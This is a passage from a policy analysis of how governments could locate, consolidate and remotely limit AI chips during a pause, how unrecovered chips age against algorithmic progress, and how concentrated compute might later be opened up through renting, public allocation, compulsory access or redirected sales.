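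The chance of recovering the chips depends heavily on how small a cluster the authority must control. An authority that needs to control only clusters of several thousand chips can use nearly every method in the table. One that must reach clusters as small as 16 chips needs many more people to cooperate and may take two years.

### Moving, buying and destroying chips

Most of the chips that a search finds could stay where they are, because the draft treaty would not require data centres with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents to move if inspectors can secure and monitor them. On the first day, governments would send staff to the major sites to stop anyone from removing chips. Owners of clusters of fewer than 1,000 H100-equivalents would have to move them into larger monitored facilities. Scher and colleagues think authorities could locate the large sites within days or weeks, but moving the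 smaller clusters could take longer because the receiving sites may first have to add capacity.

The owner of a relocated cluster would give up custody of the chips but still own them, and could use them for permitted work. This makes consolidation less drastic than confiscation and may persuade some owners to cooperate. It also means a recall can succeed without reducing the number of people who use the chips.

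Governments could encourage holders to come forward by buying their chips outright, or by offering benefits such as subsidised electricity to owners who keep their chips in a monitored facility. At the 2025 price of about $31,000 per H100, buying a million of them would cost roughly $31 billion. Scher and colleagues think such programmes could account for a large share of the recovery effort within a country, especially for small clusters. They don't think voluntary programmes would be enough, because some holders would refuse any offer and rival governments wouldn't trust the result.

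The offers would therefore have to be backed by compulsion, which could also cost money. The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution lets the government take private property for public use if it pays compensation. Scher and colleagues mention this as one possible legal route to consolidation.

Destroying a chip is the surest way to take it out of use, but only if somebody can prove it was destroyed. The draft treaty would count a broken or discarded chip as a working one until inspectors had overseen its destruction and certified it. Governments could buy broken chips at a reduced price to prevent anyone from repairing them for use in an unmonitored cluster. Selling salvaged parts would require permission.

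Scher and colleagues decided against destroying working chips on a large scale because people could go on using them for existing AI services. They acknowledge that a country that abandoned the agreement while it still had its chips might be able to train a dangerous model quickly. If governments had dismantled both the chips and the factories, rebuilding might take a decade or more. But a government that later decided the pause had been a mistake couldn't get destroyed chips back. Powering chips down would let governments use them again, though inspectors would have to keep checking that the chips stayed off.

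### Limiting chips from a distance

The methods described so far all require someone to physically reach the chip. A hardware-enabled mechanism could avoid this by letting an authorised party check or limit a chip remotely. Some proposed mechanisms would only report where a chip is, while others would restrict what it can do.

Location verification is the simplest method. A server sends a message to the chip, which signs a reply with a secret key stored inside it, and the server measures how long the reply takes. Light covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond and no signal travels faster, so a reply that arrives within two milliseconds must come from a chip no more than 300 kilometres away. A slow reply proves much less, since the chip might be nearby on a poor connection. Several servers in different places can narrow down the area. Scher and Thiergart note that this method needs no visit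 to the data centre and may reveal only the chip's general location. They regard protecting the key as the main security problem, since the method stops working if somebody extracts it.

Time-limited licences would go further by making a chip's full performance depend on regular approval. In the version that Baker and colleagues describe, a chip slows itself down unless it periodically receives a digitally signed message confirming that its owner is following the rules. An authority could then slow a chip without knowing where it was, by not renewing its licence. This would change the problem of recovering chips more than any search method could, because the holder would have to go to the authority for approval, instead of the authority having to find the chip.

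Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, the subject of Aarne and Petrie's report, would allow finer control. They would pair each AI chip with a second, secure processor. According to Scher and Thiergart, this processor could save snapshots of the AI chip's memory for inspectors to compare with what the owner claims to be running, or it could control which other chips the AI chip may exchange data with. An enclosure around the hardware could destroy the chip if it detected tampering. An authority could then keep chips out of a large training run while letting them still run existing models. Whoever held the keys would have considerable power over every owner.

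Chips already sold mostly can't report their location. Scher and colleagues say that modern AI chips have security features that might support location tracking after an update to their firmware, the basic software that controls them. But when they wrote, existing chips had no tracking firmware, and owners could decline to install it. They suggest including it in important security updates, which might persuade ordinary owners to install it but not a determined state.

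Better firmware also can't repair weaknesses in the hardware. Baker and colleagues report that researchers working alone and on small budgets have repeatedly defeated the security features of leading companies' chips. Manufacturers have commercial reasons to put speed and early release ahead of security, and they usually can't fix a flaw in the physical design after making the chip. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion, and the world's stock is now several times larger.

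Engineers could attach separate devices to existing chips instead. Scher and Thiergart estimated in late 2024 that one version of the flexible guarantees could probably be designed and tested in less than two years, and then be ready to fit to chips already in use. Scher and colleagues think retrofitting could take one to two years, but only if authorities are already tracking the chips. Engineers need to have a chip in hand to attach a device to it, so retrofitting can keep a recovered chip under control but can't help anyone find a lost one.

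Progress has been slow. In November 2025, Scher and colleagues knew of no significant advance since a 2024 study estimated that mechanisms able to withstand competent states would take two to five years to develop, with less secure versions available in months. They thought two to five more years was still the best estimate. In 2026, Barnett wrote that mechanisms for monitoring what chips do still had to advance beyond prototypes and demonstrations. He recommends that governments require always-on, tamper-resistant location checks in the next generation of AI chips. Even if governments adopted this policy at once, it would apply only to new chips, and a recall in the next few years would still have to find most existing chips by searching for them.

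### How much a census would miss

Barnett rates lost hardware as "difficult" to reverse in a list of 15 developments that could cost governments the ability to restrain AI. He gives losing track of new production the same rating, and reserves "almost impossible" for developments such as the release of a catastrophically dangerous model. These ratings are his judgments, and he gives no probabilities. His warning that widespread proliferation might in effect be irreversible sounds stronger than "difficult", but the rating also covers milder cases. For example, he thinks the situation would be more reversible if a government had placed many chips in a few hidden facilities, though only with strong political support.

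Aarne and Petrie are more hopeful. They expect that governments could set up a basic version of their oversight system, including its registry, fairly quickly, and that it could reach a very high degree of assurance given enough time. They accept that some people would still get small amounts of unregistered compute, but argue that this probably wouldn't matter for the most powerful models, which pose the greatest risk to international security.

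The best reason to expect high coverage is that relatively few facilities house most AI chips. Scher and colleagues project that authorities would register most chips quickly but take much longer to register most clusters. Their projection assumes that cluster sizes follow a Pareto distribution, in which a few very large clusters hold a large share of the chips. They fitted the distribution to data on known AI supercomputers, so it is less reliable for small, unrecorded clusters.

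Both views can be right, depending on how far the chips have spread. Suppose there are 20 million H100-equivalents, some in very large data centres and the rest in clusters of 100. A census finds every large data centre and 90% of the small clusters. The numbers in the next table are invented.

| | Mostly concentrated | Widely spread |
|---|---|---|
| Chips in large data centres | 19 million | 10 million |
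| Chips in clusters of 100 | 1 million | 10 million |
| Number of small clusters | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Share of all chips found | 99.5% | 95% |
| Chips not found | 100,000 | 1 million |

Coverage is high in both cases, but ten times as many chips stay missing when the chips are widely spread. The comparison probably overstates how well the census would work in the second case, because inspectors with ten times as many places to search are unlikely to find the same proportion of them. If they found only half of the small clusters in that case, coverage would drop to 75% and 5 million chips would be missing.

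At present the world is closer to the first column. Barnett says that relatively few large data centres hold the vast majority of AI chips, weighted by performance, which makes tracking much easier. But he expects the absolute number of chips outside those centres to grow unless governments intervene, and says the number in smaller countries is already growing rapidly. Even if coverage stayed at 99.5%, doubling the world's stock would double the number of missing chips to 200,000.

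Scher and colleagues also argue that the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. Aarne and Petrie's optimism would still be reasonable after a large increase in the stock of chips if nearly all the new ones went to big, registered data centres. It would be much harder to defend if governments or companies deliberately spread custody of chips among many small operators, the policy that proponents of the asymmetry claim warn against.

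### Holders who refuse

These estimates assume that holders let the authority look, and some would refuse.

Smugglers and their customers have already broken the law to get their chips, so they have little reason to declare them. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China, or 0.5% to 5% of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide by the end of 2025. The tenfold range reflects how little outsiders know about smuggled chips. Finding them would require informants, investigations of the repair trade and help from the Chinese authorities.

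Military sites are a different problem because the government knows where the chips are but doesn't want anyone else to see them. Barnett expects that some states may keep AI chips in sensitive military data centres and refuse to let inspectors track them. States that expected a global ban might also stockpile chips. The draft treaty would let governments protect military sites by using more automated monitoring and giving foreign inspectors less access, although Scher and colleagues admit that other countries might see this as unfair. Barnett suggests that satellite images, power supply analysis and purchase records could partly replace inspections. For military sites too small to identify from satellite images or power data, rivals would have to rely mainly on documents and intelligence.

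National governments also control whether anyone can count the chips in civilian data centres. Epoch AI's estimates imply that about 14 million of those 20 million H100-equivalents are in the United States and about 2 million are in China. A worldwide recall could not work without the consent of both governments. The draft treaty therefore makes them the first two members of its executive council and gives each a veto. If only China refused, its roughly 2 million H100-equivalents would go uncounted, which is more than OpenAI was using in total at the end of 2025.

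A country with a much smaller national computing programme could also undermine a pause. A stock of 10,000 H100-equivalents is only 0.05% of the world total, but Scher and colleagues calculate that it could complete a prohibited training run in a little over a day. A pause would need the consent of governments that have no prospect of matching the United States or China, and some of them may have built national computing centres to avoid depending on foreign companies.

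The draft treaty would put pressure on such governments by cutting off sales of AI chips and chip-making equipment to states outside it. Its members could also stop those states from renting chips abroad, impose sanctions and, as a last resort, act to disrupt a dangerous project. Barnett thinks diplomatic or economic pressure, or the threat of force, might be enough to deal with a few holdouts. But he says tracking could become infeasible if the holdouts had enough untracked hardware.

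He nevertheless rates the refusal of states to accept international verification as "reversible", which is milder than his rating for losing track of hardware. A government that turns inspectors away this year can let them in next year, perhaps because a new leader takes office or an accident changes people's minds. The lasting damage comes from any chips that move to unrecorded owners while inspectors are shut out, because a government that later agrees to cooperate can hand over only those it can still find.

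## How the importance of unrecovered chips changes with time

The remainder is the chips that stay unlocated or unmonitored after a recall. These chips wear out, and their share of the world's compute shrinks as faster ones are built each year. But software also improves, so a hidden stock of old chips may be able to do more each year even as its share shrinks. If the remainder soon stopped mattering, a government could end unmonitored sales of new chips, leave the old ones where they were and wait a few years. The distribution of compute would then partly reverse without a recall, and the asymmetry claim would be much weaker.

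### How long chips last

According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, a typical data-centre AI chip probably lasts three to six years. SpaceDaily reported in December 2025 that critics such as the investor Michael Burry thought two or three years realistic, while Nvidia defended four to six. The same article cites a 9% annual failure rate from a Meta study on its Llama model. At that rate, about 75% of chips would still work after three years and 62% after five.

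The software engineer Goedecke has collected anecdotes that suggest chips last longer. Google has said it runs eight-year-old TPUs at full utilization. The head of Amazon's cloud business said in February 2026 that the company had never retired a server with A100s, which Nvidia began making in 2020. A forum user claimed an academic cluster had lost less than 20% of its chips in six years, or under 4% a year. None of this is systematic failure data, and cloud companies benefit when investors believe their chips last.

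The shorter estimates partly reflect when chips stop being profitable. *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025), from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, points out that a data centre has limited power and that each new generation of chips does more work per watt. The owner may earn several times as much by using the same electricity for new chips, so an old chip can stop being worth running before it fails. Someone hiding chips from a recall can't easily buy replacements and may not care whether the old ones make money. Physical failure is therefore the better guide to how long unrecovered chips will stay in use, although people hiding them may also struggle to get spare parts.

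A chip still exists after a large owner retires it. If a hyperscaler sells its old chips and nobody tracks the sale, chips that were in a monitored data centre become lost. Ageing would then increase the number of lost chips.

### The remainder's share of world compute

Suppose that N H100-equivalents escape a recall and that a fraction d of those still working drops out each year. After t years, N(1 − d)ᵗ are left. If the world's stock starts at S and grows by a factor of G each year, the remainder's share of it is

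N(1 − d)ᵗ / (S × Gᵗ).

If d is constant, a chip lasts 1/d years on average, so average lives of three to six years correspond to a d of 33% to 17%.

G has recently been well above 2. Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that the world's capacity had grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Quarterly additions from new sales rose about sixfold in 2023, but Epoch AI finds that they have risen about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. It also sees some evidence of further slowing, but it is not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. Epoch AI expects capacity to grow two- to threefold a year if hyperscalers' spending keeps rising by about 70% a year, because chips also become about 30% more cost-effective each year.

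Suppose the stock starts at 15 million H100-equivalents, roughly the total in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, and doubles every year. Suppose also that 10,000 H100-equivalents escape the recall and d is 20%, which means an average life of five years. Starting from the later estimate of 20 million for the end of 2025 would make the unrecovered chips' share smaller but wouldn't change how fast it falls.

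At the start, the unrecovered chips make up about one part in 1,500 of the world's compute. After three years, 5,120 H100-equivalents remain in a world stock of 120 million, or about one part in 23,000, so the share has fallen almost sixteenfold. Growth in the world's stock accounts for a factor of eight and ageing for a factor of about two. The dispute over chip lifetimes therefore matters less here than it might seem, because the share would fall eightfold even if no chip ever failed.

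The result depends much more on how fast the total stock of chips grows. If the stock tripled every year, the hidden chips' share would fall more than fiftyfold in three years, but with growth of only 30% a year, it would fall about fourfold. Epoch AI warns that capital spending on AI is already approaching $1 trillion a year and may not keep growing rapidly after 2026. A pause could also slow the stock's growth, since developers would have less reason to buy chips if they couldn't train larger models on them. If factories stopped making AI chips, monitored and hidden chips would age together and the hidden chips' share would stay about the same.

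### What the remaining chips can do

A developer who finds a better way to train models can reach the same level of capability with less compute. This is a gain in algorithmic efficiency. Let a be the yearly gain, so that a equals 3 if the compute needed for a given capability falls to a third each year. The remainder's effective capacity after t years is then

N(1 − d)ᵗaᵗ,

measured as the number of H100-equivalents that would be needed to do the same work with today's methods.

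In the worked example, if efficiency triples every year, the 5,120 surviving H100-equivalents can do as much as about 138,000 could at the start. The effective capacity of the unrecovered stock has risen almost fourteenfold, even though nearly half its chips are gone. If efficiency does not improve, its capacity falls by nearly half.

Effective capacity grows whenever a(1 − d) is greater than 1. If d is 20%, capacity grows as long as a is above 1.25. Even if half the chips dropped out every year, in line with the most pessimistic estimates of chip life, capacity would still grow if a were above 2.

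Barnett cites published estimates of a ranging from 3 to 60. The next table gives the effective capacity of 10,000 H100-equivalents after three years for several values of a and d.

| Yearly efficiency gain (a) | 9% lost a year | 20% lost a year | 50% lost a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no progress) | 7,500 | 5,100 | 1,250 |
| 1.5 | 25,000 | 17,000 | 4,200 |
| 3 | 203,000 | 138,000 | 34,000 |
| 60 | 1.6 billion | 1.1 billion | 270 million |

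The bottom row is not a forecast, and there is good reason to doubt that anybody could keep up that rate of progress for three years. Even with 20% of chips lost each year, it would give a few thousand old chips more than fifty times the capacity of the world's entire stock at the end of 2025. The efficiency estimates are also uncertain, because researchers can't observe efficiency directly and have to infer it by comparing models that differ in size, data and purpose. Progress could also be slower than in the past period the estimates cover. But even the lowest estimate is more than twice the 1.25 needed for capacity to grow in the worked case.

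The importance of the remainder depends on how fast its holders can improve their methods, and they may do so more slowly than the leading companies. A small group in hiding would make few discoveries of its own, so it would depend on what others publish or leak. Some methods may also bring large gains only on large clusters. Both are reasons to expect a to be lower for the remainder than for the frontier. Still, if a is 3 for the frontier, it would have to be below 1.5 for the group before ageing outweighed the improvement in methods.

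Suppose that training a dangerous model now takes 100,000 H100-equivalents running for a few months, and that 10,000 escape a recall. If a is 3 and d is 20%, the unrecovered chips could do the same job in the same time after about two years and eight months. With the same d, this would take only about seven months if a were 60. If a were 1.25 or less, the unrecovered chips would never get closer to being able to do the job than they were at the start.

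### What restraining research would add

As unrecovered chips age, their share of the world's compute can fall enough to restore control without further government action, provided that the world keeps building chips and monitored sites receive them. Ageing restores control over what the unrecovered chips can do in absolute terms only if someone also slows AI research. Barnett concludes that governments would probably need some restrictions on AI research to restrain AI for more than a few months.

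Such restrictions may be harder to enforce than limits on chips. Barnett suggests that governments could track researchers and interview them regularly about their work. Relatively few people can advance the frontier, so others might notice if a government recruited the best of them into a secret programme. But researchers could move to countries that refuse to cooperate, and states might be as unwilling to open classified research programmes to inspectors as they would be to open military data centres. Restrictions on people would also be much less effective if AI systems could do the research themselves. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, has recently doubled about every month, though this doesn't show how much the agents speed up research.

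The timing of research limits matters because people can't unlearn a method. Barnett rates continued algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse, and harder to reverse than losing track of chips. Research limits can bring a down to 1 but not below it. If research in the worked case continued for two years after the recall and then stopped completely, effective capacity would rise from 10,000 to 57,600 in those two years. Chip ageing would then take nearly eight years to bring it back to 10,000.

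### Fixed dangers and contests

Whether the share or the effective capacity of the unrecovered chips matters more depends on the feared harm. Some dangers require a fixed level of capability. If a model running on these chips could guide its user through making a pathogen that nobody can yet treat, it would help little that everyone else had 20,000 times as much compute. Effective capacity is the right measure for such dangers, and the chips may become more dangerous as they age.

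Other dangers depend on a contest between attackers and defenders. For example, an attacker who uses AI to look for flaws in software competes with defenders who use AI to find and fix the same flaws. If both sides benefit equally from better algorithms, the factor a cancels out of the comparison, and the attacker's relative position worsens as the defenders install new chips. The remainder's share of compute is then a reasonable first measure of the danger, provided that the new chips are actually used for defence.

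Open-weight models, which anybody can download, give some idea of how much time defenders might have. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on its index of cyber capabilities, scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. Defenders with access to the closed models therefore had roughly that long to find and fix vulnerabilities before attackers could download something comparable. Half a year may be enough for a large software company, but probably not for a hospital that rarely updates its computers.

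If training better models were paused, defenders could still use new chips to run more copies of existing models, or to run them for longer, which makes some models more capable. But a hidden holder of unrecovered chips who ignored the pause could train better models, and so might gain on the defenders even as its share of compute fell.

The loss from failing to gather chips back, L in the formula for comparing the two policies, can therefore rise or fall over time. It tends to fall where defenders can turn their larger share of compute into protection. It rises if research continues and the danger requires a fixed capability that the unrecovered chips have not yet reached.

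### Training across separate sites

So far we have calculated N as if all the chips in the remainder could work together. After a recall, many of them would probably be in small clusters, which are the hardest to find. If 10,000 H100-equivalents survive in clusters of 16, they occupy 625 sites. Whether they can act as one large cluster depends on how well developers can train a single model over long distances.

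*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of training. In distributed training, one organisation coordinates several sites, as when OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 and Google trained Gemini 1.5 across multiple data centres. In decentralised training, many contributors supply chips and no central organisation is in charge. As of mid-2025, no project had fully decentralised its training.

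Both usually rely on data parallelism. Each site trains its own copy of the model on a different part of the data, and the sites regularly combine what their copies have learned. Traditionally, the sites had to exchange updates so often that they needed very fast connections. Newer methods reduce this exchange, often by as much as a factor of 500, so ordinary internet connections may be enough. Two startups, Prime Intellect and Nous Research, have trained models with about 10 billion weights on chips on different continents. These models did worse on benchmarks than others of similar size, though Kryś and colleagues note that the startups were mainly trying to show that the approach could work.

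These methods make scattered chips more useful together, but they don't reduce the total compute needed for training, so a remainder of 5,000 chips is still limited by its size. Kryś and colleagues expect hyperscalers to keep their lead because they have far more compute and can quickly adopt any useful advance in decentralised training.

The inefficiency of working across sites may only delay the remainder's holders. Suppose scattered chips are half as efficient as chips in one building. In the worked case, with efficiency tripling yearly, the remainder's effective capacity grows 2.4-fold a year, so halving it sets the holders back by less than ten months. That assumes they can connect their chips in the first place. The policy writer Dean Ball listed several open questions in Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, including how many sites could take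 part, how close together they would have to be, and whether different kinds of chips could work together. The last question matters because an ageing remainder is likely to be a mix of whatever chips escaped recovery. The chips may also belong to owners who don't know or trust each other.

If the holders managed to connect the chips, recovering some of them might only slow the training. Kryś and colleagues describe networks that reorganise themselves and continue when a machine drops out. A fully decentralised network would also have no central operator that a government could order to stop.

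Governments would still have some ways to respond. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters. In ordinary data parallelism, each site must hold a whole copy of the model, so a memory limit would restrict the size of the model the sites could train together. A lower limit on cluster size would also help, but governments would have to search many more premises. Internet providers could look for unusual traffic, although skilled operators might disguise it. Barnett rates advances in distributed training as difficult to reverse, and large companies and small groups continue to publish research on it.

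### Why trained models outlast the chips

The formulas describe what the unrecovered chips could train, but somebody who already has a dangerous model doesn't need to train it again. Barnett says the weights of the largest open models take up around one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Their owner can copy them without loss and move them to new hardware whenever the old hardware fails.

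A developer cannot prove that it has deleted a model's weights. Training a large model normally puts copies on many chips, and developers save more copies as they go, so a company can delete every copy it knows of and still be unable to convince a rival state that no others exist. Someone may also have extracted the weights from the hardware before the deletion. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem. He therefore considers even the development of a catastrophically dangerous model, not just its release, almost impossible to reverse. If a developer has shared the weights with only a few people, authorities might still stop them from spreading further, but would find it extremely hard to verify that nobody had made more copies.

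Running a model also takes far fewer chips than training it. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 13 can hold one terabyte of weights, and 16 leave some room for the calculations. If the 5,120 H100-equivalents left after three years were all H100s in clusters of 16, they could run 320 copies of a one-terabyte model at once. The number of chips needed for a given capability tends to fall over time. Ball noted that within 18 months of GPT-4's release, models with 8 billion weights matched it on important benchmarks, although GPT-4 reportedly had 1.8 trillion weights. Benchmarks cover only some of what a model can do, so the smaller models weren't full replacements.

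In time, the holders may not need data-centre chips. According to *Epoch AI's top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, the best open models that fit on a single consumer graphics card trailed the frontier by a year or less on several measures. If a dangerous capability followed the same path, people could run a model with that capability at home even if a government had recovered every data-centre chip.

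Kryś and colleagues argue that releasing a model's weights doesn't immediately give everybody its full capabilities, because using it on a large scale takes specialised chips that most people can't afford. Recovering chips can therefore still limit an operation that needs thousands of copies, such as a mass fraud campaign, but it does much less against someone who needs one good answer from one copy.

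This also narrows the difference between distributing and concentrating compute. In the earlier census example, 100,000 chips stayed missing when most compute was in large data centres, and a million when it was widely spread. Having ten times as many chips is a large advantage in training a new model, but 100,000 H100s in clusters of 16 could already run more than 6,000 copies of an existing one. Keeping chips concentrated therefore offers the most protection before anyone has trained a dangerous model, and much less once its weights have escaped.

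## Opening up concentrated compute later

A government that wanted to open up concentrated compute could skip the search for chips, which is the slowest part of recalling distributed compute. Proponents of the asymmetry claim usually assume that somebody could share out the chips when the need arose, but they don't specify what would change hands, how long that would take, or who could take it back.

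There are at least five ways to do it. The table lists them in order of how much control passes to others.

| Route | What others get | Who has custody afterwards | Who can take it back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renting | Use of chips under a contract | The provider | The provider, when the contract ends |
| Public allocation | Free use for an approved project | A company or public computing centre | The donor, or the body that runs the scheme |
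| Compulsory access | A legal right to rent on set terms | The provider | The legislature or regulator that granted it |
| Redirecting new sales | Ownership and custody of new chips | The new owners | Nobody, without a recall or purchase |
| Transferring existing machines | Ownership and custody of chips already in use | The new owners | Nobody, without a recall or purchase |

### Renting capacity

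Renting out compute requires no new construction, laws or public money. A provider with idle chips can give a customer access almost at once. The amount of compute can be very large, as in Anthropic's lease of all of Colossus 1.

Idle chips are hard to find, so a newcomer has to outbid somebody or wait. Colette Kress, Nvidia's chief financial officer, told investors in November 2025 that "the clouds are sold out" and that customers were fully using even the older generations of Nvidia's chips. FedScoop's *NSF's AI agenda* quotes both Kress and Ellen Zegura of the US National Science Foundation (NSF), who expects the highest prices to shut her agency out of the most advanced capacity. Large providers often prefer long contracts with the biggest AI laboratories, according to Antena 3's *O companie nouă donează Casei Albe 100 de milioane de dolari*, a Romanian broadcaster's account of a Politico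 report from October 2026.

The same account describes National Compute, a new company that pools capacity from several providers so that small customers can pay for only what they use. It aims to assemble 2 gigawatts by 2030. That could power at most about 1.6 million H100s, slightly fewer than OpenAI alone was using at the end of 2025. Customers would depend less on any single provider, but the providers would still have custody of the chips.

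Renting out compute also earns money for its owners. Corrigan (2025), in *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition*, points out that Amazon, Google and Microsoft get computing at marginal cost while other developers pay them a premium for it. The three companies can then spend their cloud profits on developing their own AI.

### Public allocations to researchers

The National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) gives American researchers free use of computers that belong to universities, federal laboratories and companies. The National Science Foundation (NSF) launched it as a pilot in January 2024. By September 2026, NSF counted over 800 research projects and more than 25 private partners.

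It takes a few months to get time on these machines. *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026) explains that reviewers consider short proposals about once a month. Successful applicants hear within three months, spend another one to three weeks getting connected, and must finish within a year. Applicants who only want to test their code can get up to three months on one machine after a two-week review.

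NAIRR provides only small amounts of compute. In January 2026, the five university centres that offered H100s through NAIRR had 1,360 of them, less than one ten-thousandth of the world's AI compute, and NAIRR users share those centres' machines with others. According to NSF, one cloud company, Voltage Park, promised a million hours on H100s, which is what 114 chips provide in a year. Selected teams can use thousands of Nvidia's newer GB200 chips at a national facility, according to *NSF Just Made the NAIRR Permanent* (2026) by Granted, a company that sells grant-writing software.

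Many parties can also withdraw a NAIRR allocation. In January 2026, Dahan and colleagues listed the cloud services of Nvidia, Amazon and Google as "On Pause", without giving a reason. By September, Granted reported that Nvidia was offering projects at least four of its servers for a month or more. Each contributing company also has a representative on the committee that matches projects to machines.

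Public machines can be shut down too. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, estimated in 2024 that NAIRR's initial capacity was about 5,000 H100-equivalents, but 87.5% of that came from one supercomputer, Summit, which was due to close that October. The scheme's legal basis is also weak. President Biden launched the pilot by executive order, and it continued after President Trump revoked the order. FedScoop's *Senators take another swing at bill to codify federal AI resource* reports that four senators reintroduced a bill to establish NAIRR in law, after earlier attempts failed in Congress. NSF has since given the scheme an operations centre, which Granted says will receive $35 million over five years.

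Europe has a larger scheme, run by the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU), an EU body through which the Union and participating countries buy supercomputers and allocate time on them. Between December 2021 and January 2026, it awarded about 145 million node hours to 2,334 projects, according to EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories Update* (2026). A node is one server, so the average project got the equivalent of about seven servers for a year. Two thirds of the servers had no AI chips. The supercomputers in operation contained 30,324 AI chips, and three new ones were due to add 27,104. Even if all these chips counted as H100s, which overstates the older models, the total would be less than 0.3% of the world's stock. The budgets for buying EuroHPC's systems total about €1.2 billion.

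European allocations are temporary as well. EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories/AI Gigafactories* (2026) gives review times from two weeks for a small test to six months for the largest scientific projects, and no allocation lasts more than 12 months. Small companies and start-ups can apply for free computing time under separate rules. Bayern Innovativ, a Bavarian innovation agency, describes a fast option of up to 50,000 chip hours over three months, enough to run about 23 chips continuously, and a larger option that can last a year.

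Public money sometimes pays for chips that researchers' own institutions keep. ACCESS's *Investing in the Future of Research* reports that NAIRR funding added 84 H100s to a supercomputer at Purdue University. Purdue keeps those chips, so no hyperscaler can switch them off. But NSF's newer $100 million programme of regional computing hubs pays mainly for coordination and training. NSF says the universities, states, companies and charities in each hub will pool their own resources to provide the compute.

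### Compulsory access

A law could require owners of compute to rent it to anyone on set terms. Corrigan describes proposals to regulate cloud providers like utilities, which would stop them from favouring some users or offering them lower prices. Governments could also require different clouds to work together and ban egress fees, the charges for moving data out of a cloud. These rules would make it easier for a developer to leave a provider, but the developer would probably move to another of the same few companies, since Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold two thirds of the world cloud market, according to Corrigan.

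A ban on favouritism doesn't add capacity, so when all the chips are busy, it gives a newcomer only an equal place in the queue. A government that wanted to guarantee access would have to reserve some chips. The five largest owners had about 14.2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. A law reserving 10% of that for researchers and small developers would give them about 1.42 million, more than Anthropic was using at the time and about 25 times as many chips as EuroHPC's current and planned systems contain.

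A law requiring owners to give others access to their compute would take longer to arrange than a lease. A legislature would have to pass it, a regulator would have to decide who qualifies and at what price, and some chips might become free only when existing contracts ended. The regulator would also need engineers who could tell whether owners were offering their best machines or their oldest. Unlike a donor, an owner couldn't legally withdraw access once the law was in force, but a later legislature could repeal the law.

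### Opening access without passing control

Under renting, public allocation or compulsory access, a hyperscaler keeps physical control of its chips, so it can still cut users off even where a law or contract forbids it.

If university researchers can't afford chips, giving them access to compute may solve the problem. Access is a weak remedy when an owner has used its compute to gain too much power, because the access lasts only as long as the owner complies or somebody can make it comply. The opening chance, o, can therefore be high for the first kind of loss and low for the second.

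Access to others' compute can still create rivals. OpenAI and Anthropic became leading developers while owning almost no hardware, and a developer that rents enough compute to train a model can keep the weights when the lease ends. But it still needs chips to run the model and to train the next one. It can switch providers if others have spare capacity. That limits the power of any single owner, but it limits several owners acting together much less.

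### Redirecting new sales

A government could leave existing chips where they are and give most new chips to new owners. Suppose the world has 20 million H100-equivalents and the stock doubles every year. The five largest owners start with 71% of it, Epoch AI's estimate for the end of 2025, but receive only 30% of new output.

At the start, the five own 14.2 million chips and everyone else owns 5.8 million. In the first year, factories make another 20 million. The five receive 6 million of these, which gives them 20.2 million out of 40 million, or about 50%. In the second year, they receive 12 million of the 40 million new chips and own 32.2 million out of 80 million, or about 40%. Their share falls without any government confiscating chips, and they end up with more than twice as much compute as they started with.

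More generally, if owners start with a share s, receive a share q of new output, and the stock grows by a factor of G each year, their share after t years is

q + (s − q)/Gᵗ.

Their share moves towards q but never falls below it, so in this example it can't drop under 30%. How fast it falls depends on how many chips factories make compared with the existing stock. The next table keeps s at 71% and q at 30%. It ignores ageing except in the row where factories make only enough chips to replace the 20% that drop out each year.

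| Chip production | Share after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock triples every year | 43.7% | 34.6% | 31.5% |
| Stock doubles every year | 50.5% | 40.3% | 35.1% |
| Stock grows 30% a year | 61.5% | 54.3% | 48.7% |
| Factories only replace old chips | 62.8% | 56.2% | 51.0% |
| Production stops | 71% | 71% | 71% |

Redirecting sales would require a body with the power to decide who may buy chips. It would have few companies to supervise, because few design and make AI chips. Sastry and colleagues list redistributing AI development within and between countries as a possible use of compute policy, though they disagree among themselves about which of the uses they list are desirable. Corrigan mentions a proposal to create a government-run cloud through the Defense Production Act, which lets the US president require companies to put government orders first. The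 proposal would direct some chips to one new public owner, but dividing most of the world's output among private buyers would require much broader powers.

The rule would also have to cover chips that companies design and keep for their own use. Google and Amazon design their own chips and use many of them in their own data centres. If such chips made up a fifth of new output (an invented figure) and the 30% limit applied only to the rest, the five would receive 44% of all new chips. Their share after two years would be about 51% instead of 40%.

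The new owners would need money, buildings and power. If sales had followed existing shares, buyers outside the five would have bought 5.8 million H100-equivalents in the first year. Under the rule, they would have to buy 14 million. If they could use only 5.8 million, factories would have no buyers for the other 8.2 million, and the five would still own about 64% of a smaller stock.

The European Union's planned AI gigafactories show roughly what new owners would have to build. EuroHPC JU expects each to have more than 100,000 AI processors, draw 100 to 250 megawatts and cost €4–5 billion. If each processor matched 2.5 H100s, 8.2 million H100-equivalents would take about 33 sites of 100,000 processors and cost €132–165 billion. The EU plans to support no more than seven gigafactories.

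They will also take time. EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026) invited bids in July 2026, with a deadline in November. EuroHPC JU will choose the winners in early 2027 and expects them to start operating within 18 months, so the first machines will be working about two years after the call. In a market that doubles every year, new owners without finished buildings would fall well behind the calculation's schedule. Even if they owned half the world's chips, many of those chips could be sitting in storage.

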